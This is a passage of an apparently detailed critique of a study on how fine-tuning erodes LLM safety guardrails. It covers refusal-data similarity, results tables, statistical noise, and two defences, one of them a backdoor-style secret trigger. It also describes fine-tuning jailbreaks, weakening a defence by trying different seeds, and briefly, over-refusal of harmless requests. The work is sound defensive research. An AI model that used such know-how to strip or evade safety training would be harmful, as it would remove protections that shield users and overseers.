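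| Gemma-2-9B | 1,000 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 5,000 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 2.4 | 4.4 |

The gaps are largest for Gemma-2-2B, at 9.9 points on average, and smallest for Llama-2-7B, the model the paper discusses most, at 2.6 points. Model size does not explain the pattern, since the gaps grow from the smaller Llama to the larger one but shrink from the smaller Gemma to the larger one. There is no obvious pattern by task either, with averages of 7.5 points for SAMSum, 5.7 for the lists, 5.0 for Alpaca and 4.9 for the harmful pairs.

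Some of these guardrails were weak before any fine-tuning, and not always equally weak. Llama-2-13B with 5,000 refusals started at 16.67% for High-Sim and 10.33% for Low-Sim, so part of the later difference was already there.

On the harmful pairs, Gemma-2-9B oddly did worse with more refusals. Its models ended between 85% and 89% with 5,000 refusals, about the same as with no safety data (86.33%), but between 49% and 54% with only 1,000. Everywhere else, more refusals either helped or made a modest difference, and Hsiung and colleagues do not comment on this case. The High-Sim and Low-Sim models still differ in the expected direction at both sizes, but an unexplained swing of over 30 points is a reason to be careful with gaps of 4 or 5 points.

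Guardrail erosion can explain at most about 7 points of the largest gap in the study, which was 20 points for Gemma-2-2B on SAMSum. After fine-tuning on that task, the High-Sim model ended at 88.33%, the Low-Sim model at 68.33%, and a Gemma-2-2B that had never seen a refusal at 75.00%. A model that loses its guardrail completely should become about as harmful as one that never had it, but the High-Sim model ended 13 points higher than the model that had never seen a refusal.

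In 15 of the 36 runs without a defence, the High-Sim model ended up more harmful than the model without safety training, often by only a few points. The Low-Sim model did so in three runs. Overlap might still be involved, but Hsiung and colleagues' explanation, that fine-tuning overwrites the safety training, does not account for a model ending up more harmful than one without safety training.

### Counting the direction of the effect

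Hsiung and colleagues' tables contain 52 comparisons between a High-Sim and a Low-Sim model on the same task with the same number of refusals. Of these, 36 involve no defence and 16 involve one of the two defences described below, which they tested only on Llama-2-7B. The High-Sim model ended up worse in 51 of the 52 comparisons, and the only exception is the harmful pairs on Llama-2-7B.

The direction of the effect is very consistent, though its size is typically modest. Without a defence, the median gap is 5 points and the mean is 5.8. Of the 52 comparisons, the 16 with a defence reuse the guardrails of Llama-2-7B, so they are not separate experiments. Of the 36 pairs of guardrails that Hsiung and colleagues trained separately, 35 differ in the predicted direction.

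The abstract gives the benefit of low similarity as "up to 10.33%", but six gaps in the tables are larger, and the largest is almost twice that. The figure matches the largest gap for the Llama models on the two harmless tasks, which occurs for Llama-2-13B on SAMSum and again for Llama-2-7B on Alpaca with one of the defences. Hsiung and colleagues do not say that the figure applies only to those models and tasks. Most gaps were about half as large as 10.33%, so the figure is also too high as a description of what a developer should expect.

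The Random subsets only partly fit the idea that damage rises steadily with similarity. If it did, Random should always fall between High-Sim and Low-Sim. It did so in 41 of the 52 comparisons and tied with Low-Sim in two more. In eight it was the worst of the three, and six of those eight were among the nine runs on Alpaca without a defence. In those runs, on the largest and most varied task, random refusals usually produced a less durable guardrail than the refusals most similar to the task.

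One possible reason is that average similarity is a poor measure for a dataset as mixed as Alpaca, because a refusal with a high average score might not closely resemble any one example in it. Hsiung and colleagues could have checked this by ranking the refusals by their similarity to their closest matches instead.

Low-Sim models were safer than Random models in 49 of the 52 comparisons, tied in two and were less safe in one. Averaged over the runs without a defence, Low-Sim models scored 4.0 points better than Random models, while High-Sim models scored only 1.8 points worse. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the claim that dissimilar refusals last longer than to the claim that similar refusals are especially fragile. The difference matters if the Low-Sim refusals are durable for some reason other than their dissimilarity.

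A random subset is also a more realistic alternative for a developer than the High-Sim one, since nobody would deliberately pick the refusals most like the customer's data. Using every available refusal is more realistic still, and Low-Sim has no clear advantage over doing so. The 5,000-refusal Low-Sim set beat the full set of 7,774 in nine of 20 comparisons.

### Adding a defence during fine-tuning

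A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can also protect the guardrail during the customer's training. Hsiung and colleagues tested two such defences on Llama-2-7B to see whether the choice of refusals still mattered. Both mix extra safety examples into the task data.

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) introduced SafeInstr. The researchers randomly sampled 2,000 questions from a set Anthropic had collected by having people try to provoke harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite the questions as instructions and to write safe responses, mostly refusals, which they checked by hand. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained models that had no guardrail. Adding about 3%, or a few hundred examples, made the models substantially safer without much loss of ability.

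Adding many more safety examples made the models refuse harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues call this exaggerated safety. Hsiung and colleagues report usefulness scores for their defended models but no test for this problem, so some of the low harmfulness scores below could come from models that refuse too much.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, proposed the other defence, which borrows a technique from attackers. In a backdoor attack, someone adds training examples that contain a hidden trigger, so that the model misbehaves whenever the trigger appears. Backdoor Enhanced Alignment uses a trigger to switch on safe behaviour instead. It works like this:

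1. The provider generates a secret prompt of 150 random tokens, which customers never see and could hardly guess.
2. It puts this prompt in front of a few safety examples and adds them to the customer's data. The customer's own examples stay as they are.
3. During fine-tuning, the model learns to associate the secret prompt with refusing harmful requests.
4. Once the model is in use, the provider silently adds the secret prompt to every request.

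The random tokens mean nothing, so the prompt should not change the model's answers to ordinary questions. Customers' harmful examples may even strengthen the association, because they show the model harmful answers without the trigger.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning models on 100 harmful examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat then failed to refuse 94.91% of harmful requests. Adding 11 ordinary safety examples reduced this to 34.91%, and adding the same 11 with the secret prompt reduced it to 3.64%, close to the original model's 3.27%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the corresponding rates were 75.64%, 60.00% and 14.91%, compared with 5.45% for the original model, so its guardrail recovered only partly. Wang and colleagues measured these rates by searching for refusal phrases, so the rates are not comparable with the classifier scores of Hsiung and colleagues.

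The method depends on the provider controlling every request. It cannot protect an open-weight model, whose users can simply leave out the secret prompt.

Hsiung and colleagues added safety examples equal to 10% of the two small task sets for both defences. For Alpaca and SAMSum they used 3% with SafeInstr and 1% with Backdoor Enhanced Alignment. These are the harmfulness scores, in per cent, for the models with 5,000 refusals:

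| Task data | Defence | High-Sim | Random | Low-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | SafeInstr | 69.67 | 66.00 | 58.67 |
| Lists | Backdoor Enhanced Alignment | 62.67 | 60.00 | 58.33 |
| Harmful pairs | SafeInstr | 46.67 | 45.00 | 40.67 |
| Harmful pairs | Backdoor Enhanced Alignment | 30.67 | 27.33 | 27.00 |
| Alpaca | SafeInstr | 27.67 | 23.00 | 17.33 |
| Alpaca | Backdoor Enhanced Alignment | 14.67 | 8.67 | 5.67 |
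| SAMSum | SafeInstr | 4.33 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| SAMSum | Backdoor Enhanced Alignment | 6.00 | 4.00 | 2.33 |

Every row shows the predicted order. With 1,000 refusals, the High-Sim models were again worse than the Low-Sim models in all eight comparisons, but the Random model was the worst in one case, at 21.67% with Backdoor Enhanced Alignment on SAMSum.

The defences had a much larger effect than the choice of refusals. On Alpaca, switching from High-Sim to Low-Sim refusals without a defence lowered the score by 5 points, from 44.67% to 39.67%. Keeping the High-Sim refusals and adding Backdoor Enhanced Alignment lowered it by 30 points, to 14.67%. Combining Low-Sim refusals with that defence lowered it to 5.67%, below the Low-Sim models' average of 6.67% before fine-tuning.

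Hsiung and colleagues describe the two kinds of protection as additive, meaning that low similarity still helps when a defence is in place. The results support this. The average gap between High-Sim and Low-Sim was 4.8 points with a defence and 2.6 points without one on the same model. The defences did not reduce usefulness much. For example, after fine-tuning on SAMSum with Backdoor Enhanced Alignment, the models with 5,000 refusals scored between 51.09% and 51.56% on ROUGE-1, slightly above the scores without a defence.

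Neither defence did well against the lists. Even with Backdoor Enhanced Alignment, which used ten examples with a secret trigger prompt, the models previously trained on 5,000 refusals gave unsafe answers to around 60% of requests, compared with 14.00% for the model that had no earlier safety training. The earlier refusals may have interfered with learning the trigger, but Hsiung and colleagues do not discuss this result and ran no experiment that would test that explanation.

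Both defences also add refusals to the task data, which makes it more similar to the safety-alignment data. If similarity itself were harmful, this should have weakened the guardrail, but the guardrail got stronger. The hypothesis therefore has to be about task examples that resemble the refusals in the model's representation space but teach the model to do something other than refuse.

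## Could something other than overlap explain the differences?

High-Sim models ended up less safe than Low-Sim models in almost every comparison. This supports the overlap hypothesis only if nothing else that affects safety differed between them. Scores from a few hundred test requests are noisy, and some High-Sim guardrails were already weaker before fine-tuning. Choosing refusals by similarity can also change their topics and wording.

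### Noise in the test

The harmfulness scores that Hsiung and colleagues report appear to come from 300 test requests, although one score, 52.84% for Llama-2-13B on Alpaca, does not fit that number. A different 300 requests would have given somewhat different scores. If two models answer unsafely at rates p₁ and p₂ on n requests each, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

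and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the High-Sim model with 5,000 refusals scored 44.67% and the Low-Sim model 39.67%, so the standard error is

√(0.4467 × 0.5533/300 + 0.3967 × 0.6033/300) = √0.00162 = 0.040

The margin of error is 7.9 points, which is larger than the 5-point gap, so the Low-Sim guardrail could be anywhere from 13 points better to 3 points worse. With the SafeInstr defence, the same two guardrails scored 27.67% and 17.33%. That gap of 10.3 points is larger than its margin of error of 6.6 points, so test noise alone is unlikely to explain it.

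Of the 36 gaps in runs without a defence, 11 are larger than their margins. Six of these are for Gemma-2-2B, four for Llama-2-13B and one for Gemma-2-9B. None of the eight gaps for Llama-2-7B is larger than its margin. If similarity made no difference, about one of the 36 gaps would be larger than its margin in the predicted direction.

Small test sets are a common problem in this field. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the usual sets of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500 items. In their worked example, a model fails on 75 of 150 prompts, and the 95% interval for its true failure rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

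The formula above is probably too strict because it is meant for models that each answered a separate set of requests, and here all the models answered the same ones. If two models tend to fail on the same requests, the difference between them is more reliable than the formula indicates. On Alpaca, the High-Sim model gave 15 more unsafe answers than the Low-Sim model. That gap would be statistically significant in a paired test if the two models got different verdicts on fewer than about 60 of the 300 requests. If their failures were unrelated, they would have differed on about 147. The paper reports only totals, so readers can't run the paired test.

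### Noise in training

Training is also partly random, because the software typically shuffles the examples using a random seed, and two runs with different seeds produce somewhat different models. Each score depends on two training runs, one to build the guardrail and one to fine-tune the model. Hsiung and colleagues give one score per model and task, and report no seeds, repeated runs or error bars.

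Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much the seed matters in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 harmless examples from either Dolly or Alpaca, with five seeds for each combination, and tested the models on SORRY-Bench. The seed mattered most for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, which fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another.

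A range of nine points across five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about four points. Two runs from that setup that differed only in their seed would be 5 or more points apart about a third of the time, and 5 points is also the median gap between High-Sim and Low-Sim models. The nine-point range was the worst case that Fraser and colleagues found, so typical seed noise is smaller. But noise can also be larger when the fine-tuning set is very small. He et al. fine-tuned on sets of 100 examples and reported standard deviations of up to 17.4 points.

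The random seed can even determine whether a safeguard appears to work. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested RepNoise, a defence that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful material. The original test had not shuffled the fine-tuning data, so it always gave the same result. They used the same model, code and settings, but shuffled the data and ran the attack with five seeds. They found that trying different seeds could be enough to make RepNoise fail, and a second defence as well.

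Noise cannot easily explain why nearly all the gaps point the same way, though. If the 36 gaps were independent, at least 35 would favour the Low-Sim model by chance about once in two billion tries. They are not, because every model answered the same requests and all the refusals came from one pool. It is more cautious to count each of the five base models as a single observation. The High-Sim guardrails did worse on average for all five, which would happen by chance once in 32 tries.

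Fraser and colleagues accept that researchers must choose between running five models once each and running one model five times, and they ask reviewers to keep this trade-off in mind. Hsiung and colleagues in effect chose single runs. Their results are good evidence that High-Sim guardrails tend to do worse, but only a rough guide to how much worse for any particular model and task.

Repeating the whole experiment would take a long time, because each guardrail takes hours to train. Repeating only the fine-tuning on the small tasks would be quick, but it wouldn't measure the randomness in training the guardrail, which matters just as much for this hypothesis.

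### Guardrails that were weaker from the start

Hsiung and colleagues write in a figure caption that the three kinds of subset "produced equally safe guardrails after safety alignment". This is true of Llama-2-7B but not of most of the other models. On Llama-2-13B and both Gemma models, the High-Sim guardrails were already weaker before any fine-tuning.

The table shows how many points worse the High-Sim models were than the Low-Sim models, averaged over the four tasks. A negative number means the Low-Sim models were worse.

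| Model | Refusals | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5,000 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5,000 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,000 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5,000 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1,000 | 2.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5,000 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,000 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 5,000 | −0.8 | 3.9 |

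The gap widened in six rows and narrowed in three. All 11 gaps that are too large to be explained by test noise come from rows where the High-Sim guardrails were already weaker before fine-tuning. In those rows, training on the High-Sim refusals may have produced guardrails that were weaker from the start, rather than ones that wear off faster.

However, an initial gap in protection does not automatically persist through fine-tuning. A guardrail's protection here is the difference between its score and that of the model with no safety training. With 5,000 refusals, the Low-Sim guardrails of Llama-2-13B began with about 61 points of protection and the High-Sim guardrails with about 54. After fine-tuning, the Low-Sim guardrails had only about 8 points left. If both had lost the same share, the gap between them would have shrunk from 6.3 points to about 1. The gap was still 5.5 points, so the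 High-Sim guardrails lost a larger share.

Weaker guardrails may lose a larger share of their protection during fine-tuning, however similar their refusals are to the fine-tuning data. On Llama-2-7B, the Random guardrail with 5,000 refusals kept about a fifth of its protection on average, while the one with 1,000 refusals kept about 4%. On Llama-2-13B and the Gemmas, the guardrails started with unequal protection, which could explain much of the gap after fine-tuning. This effect can't be separated from the effect of overlap using the published scores.

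The High-Sim and Low-Sim guardrails for Llama-2-7B and Qwen were about equally safe at the start, so these two models provide the clearest evidence. High-Sim did worse in 11 of their 12 comparisons, so the effect does not depend on unequal starting points. But the average gap was only 3.0 points, compared with 7.2 on the other three models. Three points is probably the better estimate of the effect of similarity when guardrails start out equally safe.

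Even this match is approximate, because Hsiung and colleagues average the starting scores over the four tasks. The High-Sim guardrail for Alpaca might have started weaker than its Low-Sim counterpart while the one for SAMSum started stronger. Separate scores for each task would show whether this happened, and the researchers must have had them to compute the averages.

### The number of refusals

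The High-Sim and Low-Sim subsets always contain the same number of refusals, so quantity can't explain the gaps between them. The effect of quantity is still a useful comparison for judging how much similarity matters. The table shows average harmfulness scores (%) over the four tasks, without a defence, for the 5,000-refusal subsets and the full set of 7,774.

| Model | 5,000 High-Sim | 5,000 Low-Sim | All 7,774 |
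|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 56.3 | 54.2 | 48.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 71.0 | 65.6 | 58.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.9 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.8 | 64.4 | 65.8 |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 69.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

On the Llama models, using every refusal was safer than using only the 5,000 least similar ones (Low-Sim) in seven of eight comparisons. Averaged over the tasks, the full set was safer than Low-Sim by 5.3 points on the smaller Llama and 7.5 points on the larger one. Low-Sim was safer than High-Sim by only 2.1 and 5.5 points.

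The full set consists of the Low-Sim subset plus the 2,774 refusals most similar to the task. Adding those refusals made the guardrail safer on the Llama models, whereas it should have done harm if similar refusals made a guardrail fragile. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible as the claim that similar refusals help, but less than dissimilar ones.

The Gemma and Qwen results fit that reading less well, because the Low-Sim subset was on average 1.3 to 1.7 points safer than the full set even though it contained fewer refusals. Most of this advantage comes from the 100 harmful pairs, on which the Low-Sim subset was 11.3 points safer for Gemma-2-2B, 4.3 for Gemma-2-9B and 6.7 for Qwen. On the two harmless tasks, which are closer to what an ordinary customer would upload, the full set was safer in eight of the ten comparisons across all five models.

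In defence of the hypothesis, the 5,000-refusal subsets are a weak test of similarity because the High-Sim and Low-Sim versions share so many refusals. The 1,000-refusal subsets need not share any. The average gap was larger with 1,000 refusals than with 5,000 for both Llama models and Gemma-2-2B, but smaller for Gemma-2-9B.

### Other differences between the refusals

Selecting refusals for their similarity to a task also limits how much they can differ from each other. If two vectors both have a cosine of c with a third vector, their cosine with each other is at least 2c² − 1. For c = 0.8, a high score in the Llama plots, that minimum is 0.28. For c = 0.1 it is −0.98, which is almost no restriction. Refusals close to a task must therefore be somewhat similar to each other, while refusals far from it can vary widely. So the High-Sim subset may be fragile because its refusals are too alike,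 whatever the fine-tuning task.

The Random subsets partly test whether variety explains the differences. A random sample should be about as varied as the whole collection, so if only variety mattered, the Random models should have been at least as safe as the Low-Sim models. But in the runs without a defence, the Low-Sim models were 4.0 points safer on average. Variety alone is therefore unlikely to explain the Low-Sim advantage, though it might still explain why some High-Sim guardrails did badly.

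Random subsets do not control for topic, length or wording, however. The BeaverTails questions cover many kinds of harm, and HEx-PHI tests eleven. If the refusals most similar to Alpaca happened to be mostly about drugs and theft, while the least similar ones also covered fraud, malware and hate speech, the Low-Sim model would have had more practice at refusing the kinds of requests in HEx-PHI. Length could matter too, since longer refusals give the model more text to learn from. Hsiung and colleagues do not report the harm categories, lengths or opening phrases of the refusals in each subset.

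Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets and tested whether the models' vulnerability to automated jailbreak attacks was related to features of the data such as length, sentiment, toxicity and variety of vocabulary. They report links between several of these features and the attacks' success, but with only six datasets, two of them openly harmful, it is hard to separate the features' effects. The average attack success rate rose from 18.8% before fine-tuning to between 20.0% and 21.7% after training on the four sets that were not openly harmful. They also studied task data, not refusals, so their results make a hidden difference between the subsets plausible but do not show that one exists.

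A matched control would compare two subsets that differ in similarity to the task and in as little else as possible. They would need the same number of refusals from each harm category, similar lengths and opening phrases, and about the same variety, and the models trained on them would need to be equally safe before fine-tuning. Grouping the refusals by harm category and length, then putting the most similar refusals from each group in one subset and the least similar in the other, would achieve most of this. These subsets would differ less in similarity than the existing ones, so the experiment would need more test requests and several seeds to detect an effect.

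To keep the topics identical, a researcher could also write two refusals for each harmful question, one as a numbered list like many Alpaca answers and one as a paragraph. Fraser and colleagues did something similar with task data. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B. Fine-tuning that model on its own answers did far less damage. Because only the answers had changed, they could conclude that the content of the data mattered more than the mechanics of fine-tuning.

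The easiest control would reuse the existing guardrails. Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned each High-Sim and Low-Sim guardrail only on the task used to choose its refusals. They could also fine-tune the High-Sim guardrail for Alpaca on SAMSum, and the one for SAMSum on Alpaca. The overlap hypothesis predicts that a High-Sim guardrail will be more fragile on its own task than on others. If the Low-Sim guardrail for Alpaca also lasted longer than the High-Sim one on every other task, the more likely explanation would be that it contains better refusals.

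This control would take 24 more fine-tuning runs per model and subset size, half of them on the two small tasks. It would fail if the same refusals ranked as most similar to every task, and the paper does not report how many examples the four High-Sim subsets share.

### How far the results carry

Hsiung and colleagues rebuilt a guardrail by supervised training on refusals, and they acknowledge that this may not reflect companies' multi-stage training or the extra safety systems around a deployed model. They used one way of computing similarity and a few text-only tasks, so they do not guarantee that the results apply to long conversations or to models that use tools or handle images. They also call their automatic scores "proxy signals" of real harm.

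The rebuilt guardrails were also weaker than the one in Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave no unsafe answers before fine-tuning. Of the 36 comparisons without a defence, 16 used guardrails built from only 1,000 refusals. Before fine-tuning, these models answered between 14% and 42% of harmful requests unsafely, so no careful company would release them. The largest gap in the study, 20 points, comes from this group.

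The models had between 0.6 and 13 billion weights, and all but Qwen belong to the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 generations. Companies now train much larger models, and those that offer fine-tuning as a service may add protections that customers cannot see. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it became less likely to fulfil harmful requests. They suspect that OpenAI applies its own safety measures during or after fine-tuning. This matters because Hsiung and colleagues address their advice to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

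Another limit is that the study's examples are in English, as are those of Fraser and colleagues and of Vishnubhotla and colleagues. According to Beyer and colleagues, most automatic judges were trained on English text, and safety training in one language does not reliably carry over to others. Similarity might also behave differently across languages, since some models could represent an English refusal and a Hindi task similarly and others very differently.

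The judge could also distort a comparison. Hsiung and colleagues defend automatic scoring by citing earlier work in which the test set and the judge agreed closely with human ratings. Any error that affects the High-Sim and Low-Sim models equally would not change the gap between them. But fine-tuning can change how a model writes, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that automatic judges are unreliable on incoherent answers. A model fine-tuned on SAMSum might respond to a harmful request with a summary of it, and the judge might count that as unsafe. This could be one reason some High-Sim models scored worse than models with no safety training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of the answers alongside their safety, which would help detect the problem.

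The choice of test requests can reverse a result. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, it was clearly safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench requests but more harmful on a set of requests from BeaverTails. Hsiung and colleagues measured harmfulness only on HEx-PHI, so testing a second set of requests would be a simple way to check whether the ranking of High-Sim and Low-Sim holds.

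Independent replications of the High-Sim and Low-Sim comparison are hard to find, so the case for overlap rests largely on one group's experiments. Another team could run one fairly easily, because UltraChat, BeaverTails, the task datasets and the base models are public, and the paper's ACL submission linked to source code. A useful replication would train several guardrails per subset on a model whose High-Sim and Low-Sim versions start equally safe, and test them on well over 300 requests. Detecting a true gap of 3 points at scores near 40% with unpaired tests would take more than 2,000 requests per model, or several test sets combined.

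## Why would overlap weaken a guardrail?

Hsiung and colleagues suggest two reasons why guardrails might wear off faster when the refusals used in safety training resemble the task data. Fine-tuning on similar data may overwrite the weights that produce refusals, and the model may fit too closely to a narrow set of examples. Their test of the overwriting idea is weak, but theoretical work on how neural networks forget supports part of it. According to that work, similar data do damage only if they teach the model to respond differently.

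### Overwriting

Hsiung and colleagues suppose that safety training stores refusal in a particular set of internal representations. Task examples with similar representations would activate the same pathways, so training on them would change the weights that support refusal. Because these examples train the model to give useful answers rather than refuse, it would gradually "unlearn its alignment".

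The first part of this is plausible. Each layer multiplies its incoming signals by weights, and the gradient for a weight is proportional to the signal it multiplies. If an example produces no signal at a weight's input, it does not change that weight, so similar examples should change many of the same weights.

To test this explanation, the researchers took the three Llama-2-7B guardrails built from 1,000 refusals, fine-tuned them on the 100 harmful pairs, and measured the harmfulness score (%) every five steps. Each batch had 20 examples, so five steps made one pass through the pairs.

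| Step | High-Sim | Random | Low-Sim | High-Sim minus Low-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.67 | 21.67 | 21.33 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 73.33 | 70.33 | 70.33 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 77.67 | 78.00 | 75.33 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 83.33 | 80.00 | 78.00 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 82.00 | 79.33 | 79.00 | 3.0 |

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that High-Sim models degrade faster and settle at a higher score. The scores mostly follow that order, but nearly all of the collapse occurs in all three models. In the first five steps, the High-Sim score rose by 51.7 points and the Low-Sim score by 49.0. The 3-point gap at step 5 is nine answers out of 300, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The largest gap, at step 15, is also smaller than its margin of error.

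The final scores are a bigger problem. This fine-tuning run lasts 25 steps, and the paper's main results table lists final scores of 76.67% for High-Sim and 76.33% for both Random and Low-Sim. If both tables describe the same runs, the 3-point gap at step 20 had shrunk to a single answer by step 25, so the High-Sim model did not settle at a higher level. If they describe different runs, scores for the same setup vary by about as much as the effect the tracking is meant to show.

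The harmful pairs were also a poor choice of task, because they train the model directly to comply. Tracking SAMSum would have shown more about overlap. On that task, the gap between High-Sim and Low-Sim with 1,000 refusals was 7.3 points.

A harmfulness score also doesn't show which weights changed. The curves could look the same if the High-Sim refusals were just worse training material. Hsiung and colleagues leave the search for the affected neurons to future work. A simpler check would be to compute the gradients for the task examples and for a set of refusals in each model before the first fine-tuning step. If overwriting is the cause, the two gradients should conflict more in the High-Sim model than in the Low-Sim one.

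In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) tracked a model's hidden states during fine-tuning. Earlier work had found that a small group of directions in these states controls refusal. As they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, harmful requests activated the refusal directions less and less, and the directions themselves drifted. A growing share of the change that the task called for lay along the refusal directions, and the attack success rate rose alongside these changes.

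They also penalised movement along the refusal directions during fine-tuning, and attack success rates stayed close to those of the original aligned models. This makes it more likely that the movement causes the loss of safety rather than just accompanying it.

This partly supports the overwriting explanation, because it shows that training on a task can affect the same directions that carry refusal. But the main analysis used harmful examples, and Asif and Amiri did not vary the safety-alignment data, so their results can't show whether the effect is stronger when the refusal examples resemble the fine-tuning data. Other work explains the damage differently. Guo and colleagues found that the refusal signal survives fine-tuning but is overridden by a stronger compliance signal, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that updates which at first avoid the safety directions later curve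 into them.

### A two-example illustration

A toy model shows what overwriting needs in order to work. It is purely illustrative and does not represent any of the experiments.

Suppose a model outputs a single number, the dot product of its weights and an input vector, where +1 means refusing and −1 means complying. Take one safety input and one task input, each of length 1, with cosine r between them. If safety training has set the weights equal to the safety input, the output is 1 on the safety input and r on the task input, so safety training has also pushed the model toward refusing similar inputs.

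Now the model takes one gradient step on the task input. The loss is half the squared difference between the output and a target, and the learning rate is 0.5. The step changes the weights by −0.5 × (r − target) times the task input, so the output on the safety input becomes

1 − 0.5 × r × (r − target)

The table gives this value for three cases. It also gives the output after enough steps to fit the task input exactly, and the output if the same task training had started from zero weights, without any safety training.

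| Cosine r | Task target | Safety output after one step | After many steps | After many steps, no safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1 | 0.28 | −0.44 | −0.80 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | −0.20 |
| 0.8 | +1 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 0.80 |

Overlap weakens a guardrail only when the fine-tuning task teaches the opposite of the response in the safety data. In that case, one training step on an input similar to the safety data removes most of the refusal, while one step on a dissimilar input removes little. If the task teaches the same response, the refusal gets slightly stronger.

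The conflict does not have to be complete. The safety output falls whenever the target is lower than r, the output the model already produces on the task input. With r = 0.8 and a neutral target of 0, it falls to 0.68. A harmless task could therefore weaken a guardrail when the model has become slightly too likely to refuse requests of that kind, because learning to answer them also makes it less likely to refuse similar requests.

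The last two columns show how much of the safety training survives. They differ by 1 − r² in every row, which is 0.36 for r = 0.8 and 0.96 for r = 0.2. In this model, the amount of earlier training left depends on the cosine, while the target determines what replaces the rest.

The toy model fits only some of the findings of Hsiung and colleagues. The harmful pairs and every subset of refusals consist of harmful requests, so r is presumably high for all three guardrails, and the target is −1. All three should collapse, and they did. But 1 − r² is never negative, so earlier safety training should never leave a model worse off than no safety training, yet many of the High-Sim models ended up worse off.

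In the toy model, the cosine r compares only the inputs, but the vectors that Hsiung and colleagues use also reflect the answer. Their score could therefore be high because the responses are alike, and in the toy model similar responses make overlap harmless.

### Similarity and forgetting in other networks

A neural network that learns one task and then another often gets much worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Losing guardrails through fine-tuning can be seen as an example, with refusing as the first task. Researchers in continual learning, the study of training on a sequence of tasks, have asked for years whether similar tasks cause more forgetting or less.

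Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, separated two kinds of similarity in a linear network. Input similarity, ρa, measures how alike the inputs of the two tasks are. Readout similarity, ρb, measures how alike the rules are that link inputs to correct outputs. After the network has learned both tasks, its retention of the first is

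1 − ρa² × (ρa² − 2ρaρb + 1)

A value of 1 means that the network has forgotten nothing, and 0 means that it does no better on the first task than it did before any training. The table gives some values of the formula.

| Input similarity ρa | Retention if the rules are unrelated (ρb = 0) | Retention if the rules are the same (ρb = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
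| 1.0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

When the two tasks have unrelated rules, forgetting increases with input similarity across the whole range, as the overlap hypothesis requires. When they share the same rule, there is little forgetting at any similarity. Hiratani concludes that similar inputs with dissimilar readouts are the worst combination, and that dissimilar inputs with similar readouts are relatively benign. The formulas also reproduce the toy model's result that learning the first task before the second reduces the final error on the first by a fraction 1 − ρa², compared with learning only the second.

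Other studies report that forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) proves a bound on forgetting for a simplified network whose features stay frozen during the second task. The change in the old task's outputs is at most the product of the learning rate, the overlap between the features of old and new data, and the size of the new task's error signal. Forgetting in this network therefore requires overlap, but overlap is not sufficient, because if the second task is identical to the first, the network just trains longer on the same data.

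The same study also included experiments with small photographs. A network trained to tell two kinds of object apart forgot less when it next learned another pair of objects than when it learned a pair of animals. But a network first trained on two animals and two objects together forgot more about the classes that resembled the new ones. The study's explanation is that the second network had learned to represent animals and objects differently, so the dissimilar task no longer interfered. When the images of the two tasks were blended in varying proportions, forgetting was worst at an intermediate blend.

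Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, derived the same peak for two-layer networks with separate output weights for each task. A chat model uses the same output weights for refusals and for everything else, which leaves more room for conflict between them.

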